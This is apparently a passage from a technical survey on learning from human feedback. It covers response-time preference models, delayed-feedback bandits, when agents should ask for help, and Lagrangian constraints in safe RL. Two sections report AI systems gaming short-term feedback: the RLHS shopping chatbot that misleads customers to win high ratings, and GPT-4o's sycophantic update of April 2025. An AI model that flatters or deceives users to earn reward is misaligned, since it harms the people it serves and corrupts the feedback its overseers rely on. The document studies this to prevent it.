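|---|---|---|---|---|
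| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.25 | 190 |

Dividing 0.46 by 0.92 gives 0.5, and dividing 0.96 by 0.48 gives 2. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a gap of $2\mu$. Doubling $\mu$ from 2 to 4 changes fewer than 2% of the choices but nearly halves the response time. The last column shows how many more answers a learner needs to estimate $\mu$ as precisely from labels alone as from labels and times together. Times add little information when the choice is close and a lot when nearly everybody would pick the same option.

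For a given pair, the model predicts the same average time for right and wrong answers, so a slow answer is not a sign that the person has picked the wrong option. Across pairs, slow answers are wrong more often only because they tend to come from close pairs. But in difficult tasks, people's errors are often faster than their correct answers. An extended model explains this by letting the evidence start at a random point between the boundaries.

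Using response times also changes the effect of flipped labels. If the supervisor presses the wrong button 10% of the time and the slip doesn't affect the timing, the mean choice is multiplied by 0.8 and the mean time stays the same. Their ratio is then 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 1.6 instead of 2. With labels alone, flips shrink large gaps most, which was enough to make a hasty delivery policy look better than a careful one. With accurate times, every gap shrinks in the same proportion, so the careful policy stays ahead.

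### Finding the best option in limited time

In a bandit problem, a learner tests several options to find the best one. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed a learner that has a person compare pairs of options until a fixed amount of time runs out. For each pair, the learner divides the average choice by the average deciding time. A linear regression on these ratios then estimates how much the person values each feature of the options. After each round, the learner drops the options with the lowest estimated value.

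A learner that doesn't use response times could ask mainly about pairs of options that a person values almost equally, where labels are most informative. But it would have to identify those pairs in advance, and people take longest to answer questions about them.

To test the method, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and then simulated that person's answers. Using response times lowered the risk of recommending the wrong option in all three datasets. The simulated people had the participants' preferences and caution but were never distracted, so this is evidence about the method's efficiency more than about human response times.

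### Learning from one answer per pair

The bandit learner can ask the same question several times and average the answers. Preference datasets often have only one answer for each pair, and dividing a single choice by a single time gives a poor estimate. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the division by training on the loss

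$$\frac{t}{2}\,\mu^2-y\,\mu$$

Averaged over many answers, this loss is lowest at $\mu=\mathbb{E}[y]/\mathbb{E}[t]$. A model that predicts $\mu$ from the features of the options can therefore learn even when each pair appears only once. The loss also works for other accounts of decision-making, as long as the model can represent that ratio.

One test used real choices and response times from 100 people, who had chosen between a smaller sum of money immediately and ten dollars later. For each person, a model trained on 100 choices predicted about 40 others. The average error rate was already low using the choices alone, at 7.5%, and fell to 6.3% with response times, or about one fewer mistake in every 80 predictions.

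The predicted times were less exact. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, the share would be about 80% or lower, so people's times varied less than the model predicts.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a different loss, which starts from a rough reward estimate $\hat\mu$ and an estimated mean time $\hat t$ for each pair:

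$$\big(y-(t-\hat t)\,\hat\mu-\mu\,\hat t\big)^2$$

Errors in the two estimates mostly cancel. Suppose the true difference is 2, the rough estimate of it is 1.6, and the estimated mean time is 10% too long. Dividing the mean choice by that time would give 1.82, but this loss is lowest at 1.96. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are small.

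For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner has only labels, but polynomially when it also has response times. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs, adding response times reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 with boundaries at 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 with boundaries at 2.5. A learner trained with a simpler loss, without the cancellation, picked the better option about as well, so most of the improvement in choices came from the response times.

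Their largest test used images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human preferences between generated pictures. However, an existing scoring model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated all the choices and response times. The method did better than learning from labels alone, but the response times were simulated with the same model that the method assumes.

### Raters with different preferences

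Response times may also help a reward model adapt to a new rater. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, gave a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, a few comparisons from a new kind of rater and had it predict that rater's next choice. The network's weights stayed fixed, so it had to infer the rater's preferences from the examples.

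They proved that a simple transformer can remain wrong about some raters however many labels it receives, because it averages the labels and then applies one fixed linear formula. Suppose two raters have reward differences of 0.5 and 2 for the same pair, so their average labels are 0.46 and 0.96. Multiplying the averages by 1.08 gives the correct 0.5 for the first rater but 1.04 instead of 2 for the second. No single multiplier works for both, because $\tanh$ compresses the larger difference more. With response times, the ratio gives 0.5 and 2 directly, so a linear formula is enough.

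The proof covers only a network with one layer and a linear formula. A learner that could undo the curve of $\tanh$ would recover both numbers from enough labels alone. The result that uses response times also depends on averaging the answers of many people who share the same preferences.

In simulations, GPT-2, a larger transformer, predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters with 69.4% accuracy from labels alone and 87.5% from labels and response times. For familiar kinds of rater, adding response times lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also used real answers from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. After 16 examples, accuracy for unfamiliar participants was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. After four examples, the difference was only 2.4 percentage points.

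When the dataset doesn't record who gave which answer, the average label can also favour the wrong option. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer a gentle robot, with $\mu=0.5$, and 30% strongly prefer a fast one, with $\mu=-2$. The average preference is $0.35-0.60=-0.25$, in favour of the fast robot, but the average label is about +0.03, in favour of the gentle one. Dividing the average label by the average time doesn't help, because it cannot change the sign.

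*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a weight based on how long that answer took. The weights make each person's weighted answers average to that person's $\mu$, so the overall average is correct for any mixture of people. With boundaries at 1 and −1, an answer after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 9, one after 0.5 units has a weight of about 1, and one after 2 units has a weight near 0.

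The boundary doesn't have to be known in advance, but the method assumes it is the same for everyone. The method estimates the boundary mainly from the fastest answers, so careless clicks are a serious risk, because they would distort the estimate and also receive the largest weights.

Echenique and colleagues tested this on 98 of the people who had chosen between money now and money later. They measured the angle between the estimated preferences and the average of the participants' individual preferences. It was about 3.6 degrees when the estimate used response times and 6.5 degrees when it didn't, so both estimates were close to the average. But the individual preferences were themselves estimated from labels alone, so the test doesn't show how close either estimate was to the true preferences.

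### Reading, distraction and fatigue

A recorded response time includes more than the decision. The person also has to read or watch the options, and the interface takes time to register the answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, for example, spent part of each response time watching the clips.

Even a constant delay distorts the ratio, because it lengthens quick answers by a larger proportion than slow ones. If every recorded time is 0.3 units too long, a difference of 0.5 is estimated as 0.38 and a difference of 2 as 1.23. With a delay of one unit, the hasty delivery policy would again rank above the careful one, even if every label were correct.

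Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that this extra time is constant and known for each person. When they left it in the recorded times, their learner did about as well, probably because it only has to rank the options correctly to find the best one. A small mistake about the extra time seems to matter more than Sawarni and colleagues suggest. They argue that it has only a second-order effect on their estimates, but it affects both the recorded times and the mean estimated from them. If both are 0.1 units too long, their loss gives an estimate of about 1.66 when the true difference is 2, and the error grows roughly in proportion to the excess.

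Reading time is harder to correct for because it varies from pair to pair. A strong preference between two long answers can take longer to report than a weak preference between two short ones. Fatigue can have the opposite effect and make a preference look stronger than it is. If a tired rater answers after gathering half as much evidence, the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5, and a difference of 0.5 looks like 1. The rater's choices also become less reliable.

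*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of answer times within groups where the times should be comparable, such as answers by the same person about texts of similar length. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. Suppose a group has two comparisons, with predicted gaps of 2 and 0.5 in favour of the chosen options. The loss is 0.78 if the comparison with the larger gap was answered faster and 1.93 if it was answered more slowly. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

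In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, *ResponseRank* matched label-only training with 61% to 83% of the data. With times from the drift-diffusion model, its accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 76.3% for labels alone. The grouping was essential to this gain. Putting all the raters in one group lowered accuracy to 69.9%, and shuffling the times within groups lowered it to 67.2%, so handling the times badly was worse than leaving them out.

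| Method | Treatment of extra time | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Subtracts a known constant for each person | Simulated answers fitted to three human datasets |
| Echenique, Fallah and Jordan | Fits a separate model to each person | 100 people choosing money now or later |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Subtracts a known delay and can cap very long times | None for times, which were all simulated |
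| Kaufmann and colleagues | Compares times only within similar groups | 227 crowdworkers comparing written answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Averages over people with the same preferences | 42 people choosing food |
| Echenique and colleagues | Assumes one boundary for everybody, with a possible adjustment for extra time | 98 of the same 100 people |

Only the crowdworker test resembles rating a language model's answers. In that test, Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by rater and text length, but training on the ranked times still gave poor results, probably because the recorded times also included judging how strong each preference was, scoring separate qualities and writing justifications. Agreement between four raters was a much better guide to preference strength. Using it instead of time raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage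 points over labels alone.

Response times did help when people were choosing between sums of money or familiar foods, which take little reading. Comparing short robot clips of equal length may be closer to those tasks than comparing long written answers, because every pair of clips takes about the same time to watch. A designer who wants to use response times could log the choice before asking for any explanation, then check whether shuffling the times makes the reward model worse.

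## When is it worth waiting or paying for better feedback?

A supervisor who watches the delivery robot hand over a parcel can press "good" within a second. The recipient can give a better-informed judgement after opening the parcel the next morning and seeing whether the contents survived. But by then, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day will have handled about 50 more parcels in the same way. The robot could also ask the supervisor for advice before acting, which takes up the supervisor's time and may leave the robot idle. Delays like these last from minutes to months, so the fraction of a second it takes to press a button hardly matters here.

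### What a delay costs a learner

The cost of waiting is easiest to calculate in a contextual bandit problem. In each round the learner sees a context $x_t$, such as the browsing history of a visitor to a website, and picks one of $K$ actions, such as which advertisement to show. The action leads to a loss between 0 and 1 and has no effect on the next context. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds and that of the best fixed policy $\pi_\star$:

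$$\mathcal R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(x_t,a_t)-\ell(x_t,\pi_\star(x_t))\big]$$

Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation and Delayed Feedback*, studied learners that find out each loss only after a delay, which can differ from round to round. Their simplest learner chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of policies. It keeps a weight for each policy and lowers the weights of those that favoured costly actions. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ the sum of all the delays, the expected regret is at most

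$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\eta}+\eta KT+2\eta D$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to shift its weight to the best policy. A large $\eta$ makes it overreact to individual losses, which is the second term. The third term is the price of delay. While losses are on their way, the learner acts on outdated weights, and these are further out of date if each loss changes them a lot. The best compromise gives a regret of order

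$$\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}+\sqrt{D\log|\Pi|}$$

With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100 rounds each, $KT$ is 100,000 and $D$ is 1,000,000, so the delay term is about 3.2 times the other term. For a constant delay of $d$ rounds, the ratio is $\sqrt{d/K}$, so the delay term is larger when the delay lasts more rounds than there are actions. The average regret per round still falls towards zero, but the full bound implies that the learner needs roughly 20 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee as with immediate feedback. Levy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

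Adding robots to the fleet doesn't reduce the average regret that delay adds per delivery. Suppose all the robots share one policy and each report takes a day. Doubling the fleet doubles the total number of deliveries, but it also doubles the number the robots make before each report arrives. After 100 days, the delay term adds about $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ times $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|}$ to the average regret per delivery, whatever the size of the fleet.

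Large systems cannot keep a weight for every policy, so they use a model that predicts the loss of each action. Delay can then do far more damage. Levy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is a problem in which a one-round delay makes regret grow in proportion to $T$, even though the prediction model would have made no errors without the delay. This is possible because a model can be accurate in every round and still change so much between rounds that its previous version is useless. If the model changes only slowly and losses arrive in order, regret no longer has to grow in proportion to $T$, but the delay term in their bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the longest delay, which is 10 in the example. Their lower bound leaves open whether this extra factor is necessary.

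In episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent repeatedly attempts a task with several steps, an uncorrected mistake also changes which states the agent visits next. The bandit bound doesn't account for this, so it can't be applied to the delivery robot without changes. The two settings do share techniques. Levy and colleagues' method for estimating losses from late feedback builds on work by Jin and colleagues on reinforcement learning in problems with few enough states to list in a table.

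### Predicting a late result from early signs

Waiting does less harm if something useful arrives in the meantime. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the aim was to find shows that people would keep listening to. The reward for a recommendation was the number of days, out of the first 60, on which the listener played the show. These results take 60 days to arrive, so a show is no longer new by the time it has any.

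Their algorithm uses records of older shows to estimate how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. When a new show has ten days of data, a statistical model uses these relationships to estimate its 60-day average and how uncertain that estimate is. For each recommendation, the algorithm draws one plausible 60-day average for every show and picks the show with the highest draw. This technique, called Thompson sampling, means that shows with uncertain estimates still get recommended sometimes. As more days of data come in, the estimates become more certain, and real 60-day results eventually replace them.

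Early data lower the bound on regret, and they lower it more when they predict the final outcome better. If outcomes are normally distributed, the bound is multiplied by the standard deviation of the uncertainty about a show's true average with the early data, divided by the standard deviation without them. Suppose nobody has reached day 60 yet, and early listening, averaged over many people, has a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day result across shows. The factor is then $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$, a 40% reduction. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.95, a reduction of only 5%.

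If the early data reveal nothing, the bound on average regret over $T$ days includes the term

$$\frac{60}{T}\,s\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal A|}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of shows and $s$ is the standard deviation of their true averages. With ten shows, this is about $1.07s$ over the first 120 days, and no number of extra listeners reduces it. A perfect early sign removes it entirely.

On Spotify's data, predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In a live test, Zhang and colleagues found a significant benefit over a system that didn't use partial results, and Spotify now uses the idea in its recommender. The delivery robot could similarly use a sensor that records jolts during the handover, if past jolts predict which recipients report damage.

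### Judging before the consequences are visible

An early sign is much less reliable when the agent can influence it directly. Spotify's algorithm chooses among existing shows and cannot rewrite a show to win more plays in the first week. But a chatbot writes its own answers, so it can learn to produce whatever earns a good rating at the end of the conversation.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot, unlike the customer, can see the features of three products. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

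A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims affect that guess. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the purchase and its outcome first, then ask for the rating. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys and on the product's real features, so the chatbot gains nothing by overstating them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the simulator during training.

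A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate judgements earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's true utility fell to −0.71. Training on judgements made after seeing simulated outcomes lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. The simulator didn't need to be especially good, since the utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

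Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of a slightly larger chatbot. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
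| Regret rate, from choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained one. Yet customers of the other chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. First ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot.

Simulated hindsight avoids the wait, but only when a simulator can work out the consequences. In the shop, the simulator has to check one product against one requirement. Other consequences take longer to appear, and stopping the simulation after $N$ steps leaves an error in the comparison between two policies. Liang and colleagues bound this error by $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.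 With $\gamma=0.99$, it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so a designer who cares about the distant future needs a much longer simulation.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem of hasty ratings with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

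OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

How much the ratings contributed to the problem is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI called its conclusion an early assessment. Neither account compares the model with a version trained without the thumbs data.

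The tests before release show the risk of haste more clearly. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, and the results looked good. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Like the new reward signal, these measure short-term reactions, so they were unlikely to expose its faults. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That makes it harder for a model to earn reward through flattery, but it also brings back the delay in getting feedback.

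### Asking when the answer is worth more than its cost

An agent can ask for information before it acts, instead of waiting for a verdict afterward. Suppose the delivery robot believes there is a 70% chance that the lobby is clear. As before, the lobby route is worth 0.9 and the corridor 0.729. If the robot enters the lobby and finds it blocked, it has to turn back and take the corridor, which makes six moves in total and lowers the value to about 0.59. Trying the lobby first is worth $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.59\approx0.807$, which is more than the 0.729 for going straight to the corridor.

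If the supervisor can tell the robot whether the lobby is clear, the expected value rises by 0.042 to $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.729\approx0.849$, so the robot should ask if the question costs less than 0.042. But if the robot has to stand still for one step while it waits, discounting reduces 0.849 to 0.764. It would then do better to try the lobby without asking, even if the supervisor's time were free.

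Errors also make the answer less valuable. If the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, the value of an immediate answer drops from 0.042 to 0.025. Above an error rate of about 26%, the robot should try the lobby whatever the supervisor says, so the answer is worth nothing.

*When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) gives a general version of this rule for robots that combine a fast policy with a slower, more expensive AI module. The value of help in a state is the probability that the fast policy fails there, multiplied by the average gain from help when it does. The best schedule asks for help exactly when this value exceeds the cost. The helper is a program, but the same calculation applies to a person.

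Sometimes a fixed timetable is best. If failures are equally likely in every state and last until the next request for help, asking every $k$ steps costs $c/k$ per step, where $c$ is the cost of a question. A failure starts halfway between two questions on average, so with a failure probability of $\pi$ per step and a cost of $w$ for each failed step, failures cost about $w\pi k/2$ per step. The total is lowest at

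$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{w\pi}}$$

With $c=2$, $w=1$ and $\pi=0.01$, the robot should ask every 20 steps. A more complex rule is better only if failures are concentrated in certain states and the robot can recognise those states. In Zhang's simulation, estimating the value of help raised the success rate from 76.2% to 82.5% when the robot asked on a quarter of its steps. The advantage disappeared when failures were equally likely in every state, or when the estimates were invalid on most steps.

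Most agents cannot calculate the value of an answer directly, so designers use substitutes such as the agent's uncertainty. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that requests feedback after each attempt on the actions the agent is least certain about. Agents using it learned faster in most of the tasks tested. But an answer can have no value even when uncertainty is high, as when a robot cannot tell which of two corridors is better because they are equally good.

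In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) instead propose SPARQ, a method that asks for a corrective action when performance gets worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It has a fixed budget of questions and a minimum gap between them. In a simulated task, a robot arm learning to pick up a cube succeeded every time with SPARQ, which used 13.2% of the budget. It also succeeded every time when it asked at every opportunity, which used 26.6%. Without help it succeeded 61% of the time.

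However, asking at random moments also gave a perfect success rate and used 12.6% of the budget. The experiment shows that half the questions were unnecessary, but gives no evidence that SPARQ chose better moments. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think the task was too easy for the timing to matter.

The price set for each question also affects which method does best. At 0.05 per question, asking constantly had the highest return after costs, at 198.4 compared with 192.4 for SPARQ. Based on the average number of questions per success, each question would have had to cost roughly 9 for SPARQ to have the higher return. Whether to ask less often therefore depends on how much the supervisor's attention is worth.

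### How long an answer stays useful

An answer also becomes less valuable as the agent commits to a course of action. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this for language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They removed one piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally takes. In some tasks the missing piece was the goal, such as what the finished product should be, and in others it was an input, such as which data to use.

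The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Missing information | Never missing | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
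| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while information about inputs remains useful until about 50%. They reason that the goal affects almost every action, so early work towards the wrong goal is mostly wasted. An input affects only some steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

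These cut-offs come mainly from MCP-Atlas, where tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls on the first or second action. Even there, learning the goal 30% of the way through raised success from 40% to 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers were much better than none. A third benchmark, which simulates office work, showed no reliable effect for goals, partly because the models seldom succeeded even with full instructions. The evidence supports asking about the goal early, but not a general deadline at the 10% mark.

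When the models could decide when to ask, they tended to ask late or not at all. In 100 office tasks each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often didn't guarantee better results, since GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%.

### Charging separately for delay, search and attention

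An agent may be able to find an answer without asking a person, for example by searching old records. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the decision whether to ask, with a separate cost for each part. Each period a task stays unfinished costs $w$, and each search costs $c$. Sending a question costs $\kappa$ for the interruption, and the person's time to answer it costs $\eta$. The person is available in each period with probability $a$, and the agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

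Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the answer, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose the agent has sent its question, has no other work to do, and the person is busy. A successful search would save the answering cost and an average wait of $1/a$ periods, so another search is worthwhile if

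$$q(k)\Big(\eta+\frac{w}{a}\Big)>c$$

For example, a period of delay and an answer might each cost 1, a search might cost 0.1, and the person might be available half the time. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the agent should give up after five failed searches. When it should send the question depends on $\kappa$, the cost of interrupting the person. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, it should ask immediately and search while it waits. At $\kappa=3$ it should ask after one failed search, and at $\kappa=8$ after three.

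An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, even though it has less reason to be impatient. Searching for an answer takes time from its other work, but it can keep working while a person answers. An idle agent loses nothing by searching first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, giving the agent one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

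Questions also delay each other when several agents share a supervisor. Suppose two agents must wait for an answer before acting, and each period of delay adds 4 to the total cost for one and 1 for the other. If the supervisor is available half the time, answering the more urgent agent first makes the other wait two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total cost. More complicated cases have no simple order of priority. It may be best to answer an urgent question first when only two are waiting, but adding a third can make it better to answer a less urgent one while the urgent agent searches the records.

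Wang and colleagues' policy estimates these effects by solving the problem exactly for every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the minimum. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking.

They also tried the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers, using a script in place of the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored competition for the person's attention. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks (standard deviation 27.2%). When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost the same, because the best choice was to ask every question without searching.

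The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it overstates the value of asking a supervisor who makes mistakes. It also applies the same penalty for each period of delay, which suits a parcel that becomes steadily less useful but not one that has to arrive by noon.

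## Should lateness be charged as a lower reward or as a constraint?

If every extra minute of lateness does a little more harm, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each minute. A promise that at most one parcel in ten will arrive after noon is a constraint that the agent has to meet. To keep that promise with a penalty, the designer must guess how large a penalty will make the agent late exactly that often. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) recommends penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away.

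### Guessing the price

Suppose the delivery robot can stop on its way to collect a second parcel. The stop earns an extra 0.3 but makes the first parcel late half the time. If the robot stops on a share $p$ of its trips and pays a penalty $\beta$ for each late parcel, its average gain per trip is

$$(0.3-0.5\,\beta)\,p$$

With a penalty below 0.6, the robot does best by always stopping, and half its first parcels are late. Above 0.6 it never stops, although the customer would have accepted some lateness. The best policy within the limit is to stop on one trip in five, but no penalty makes the robot prefer that policy, because even at exactly 0.6 every value of $p$ is equally good.

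Trained agents can jump between extremes in the same way. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that ignored a safety cost when the penalty coefficient was 1. With a coefficient of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

Searching for a workable penalty coefficient is slow because each guess takes a full training run. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, it took seven runs to find a coefficient that removed half of a network's connections. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 coefficients they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did.

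### Letting the price adjust itself

The Lagrangian method finds the price during training. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The method looks for a policy and a multiplier $\lambda$ that solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

The agent treats $\lambda$ as the current price of cost and improves its policy. The algorithm then measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ and moves the price with a step size $\eta$:

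$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent is under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. A fixed penalty is the special case where the step size $\eta$ is 0. The designer still has to choose $\eta$, but a poor choice mostly affects how well the algorithm solves the problem, whereas a poor penalty changes the problem. Ramirez and colleagues' classifier reached its target with 15 of the step sizes on the same grid of 20 values.

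In the parcel example, let $d=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, and suppose the price is 0.595. The robot always stops, half the parcels are late, and the price rises by $0.1\times(0.5-0.1)=0.04$ to 0.635. At that price the robot never stops, so the price falls by 0.01 per update and is back at 0.595 after four updates. Over these five updates, one parcel in ten is late, as the customer asked. But the robot always stops for one update and never stops for the other four, so a designer who ends training at the wrong moment gets a policy that makes half the parcels late. Real agents change more gradually, but they can oscillate in the same way.

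Each update raises the price by at least $\eta$ times the excess cost. Over $K$ updates, the average excess is therefore at most

$$\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If the penalty weight stays between 0.595 and 0.635, that is at most 0.004 after 100 updates. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, and notes that the bound limits neither the number of episodes that break the constraint nor how much the policy swings. It also gives a case in which the penalty weight grows without limit. If the model that predicts costs does not predict that an action is unsafe, a higher penalty weight gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

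Late reports make the swings larger. If each measurement in the parcel example arrives one update late, the robot stops for two updates, then does not stop for the next eight. The long-run average is still one in ten, but the penalty ranges from 0.585 to 0.665.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) changes the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly, so that the policy can adapt to each value of the multiplier. The agent may therefore break the limit for a long time before the multiplier is high enough. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the usual update as a controller that responds only to accumulated error. It adds a term for the current error and, optionally, one for how fast the cost is rising. In simulated robot tasks, the current-error term removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns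 high.

### A penalty on the excess

A penalty can reproduce a limit if it charges only for the excess. Suppose the robot pays $\rho$ times the amount by which its average rate of lateness exceeds 10%. Its gain is

$$0.3\,p-\rho\,\max(0,\ 0.5\,p-0.1)$$

which is highest at $p=0.2$ for every $\rho$ above 0.6. The designer no longer has to find an exact value, only one that is large enough. Squaring the excess loses this advantage, because the best policy is then late on an extra $0.3/\rho$ of trips. That makes 15% of parcels late at $\rho=6$ and 11% at $\rho=30$.

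*CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, usually match a constraint only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Large coefficients can also make training noisier and the policy too cautious. Smooth penalties of this kind depend on an average over many trips, so a designer cannot apply them by subtracting a fixed amount for each late parcel.

### Do automatic multipliers do better in practice?

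Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed and automatic multipliers on eight simulated robot tasks, with two cost limits per task. To choose the fixed multipliers, they tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on every task. They ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 2,480 training runs.

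By the end of training, the average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings with the tuned fixed multiplier, in 4 with the ordinary update, and in 7 with an update that also responds to the current error. The ordinary update exceeded a limit by at most 11%, while the fixed multiplier once exceeded a limit of 400 by 27%. On the four speed-limited tasks with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier kept costs further below the limit than necessary, between 0.5 and 6.3.

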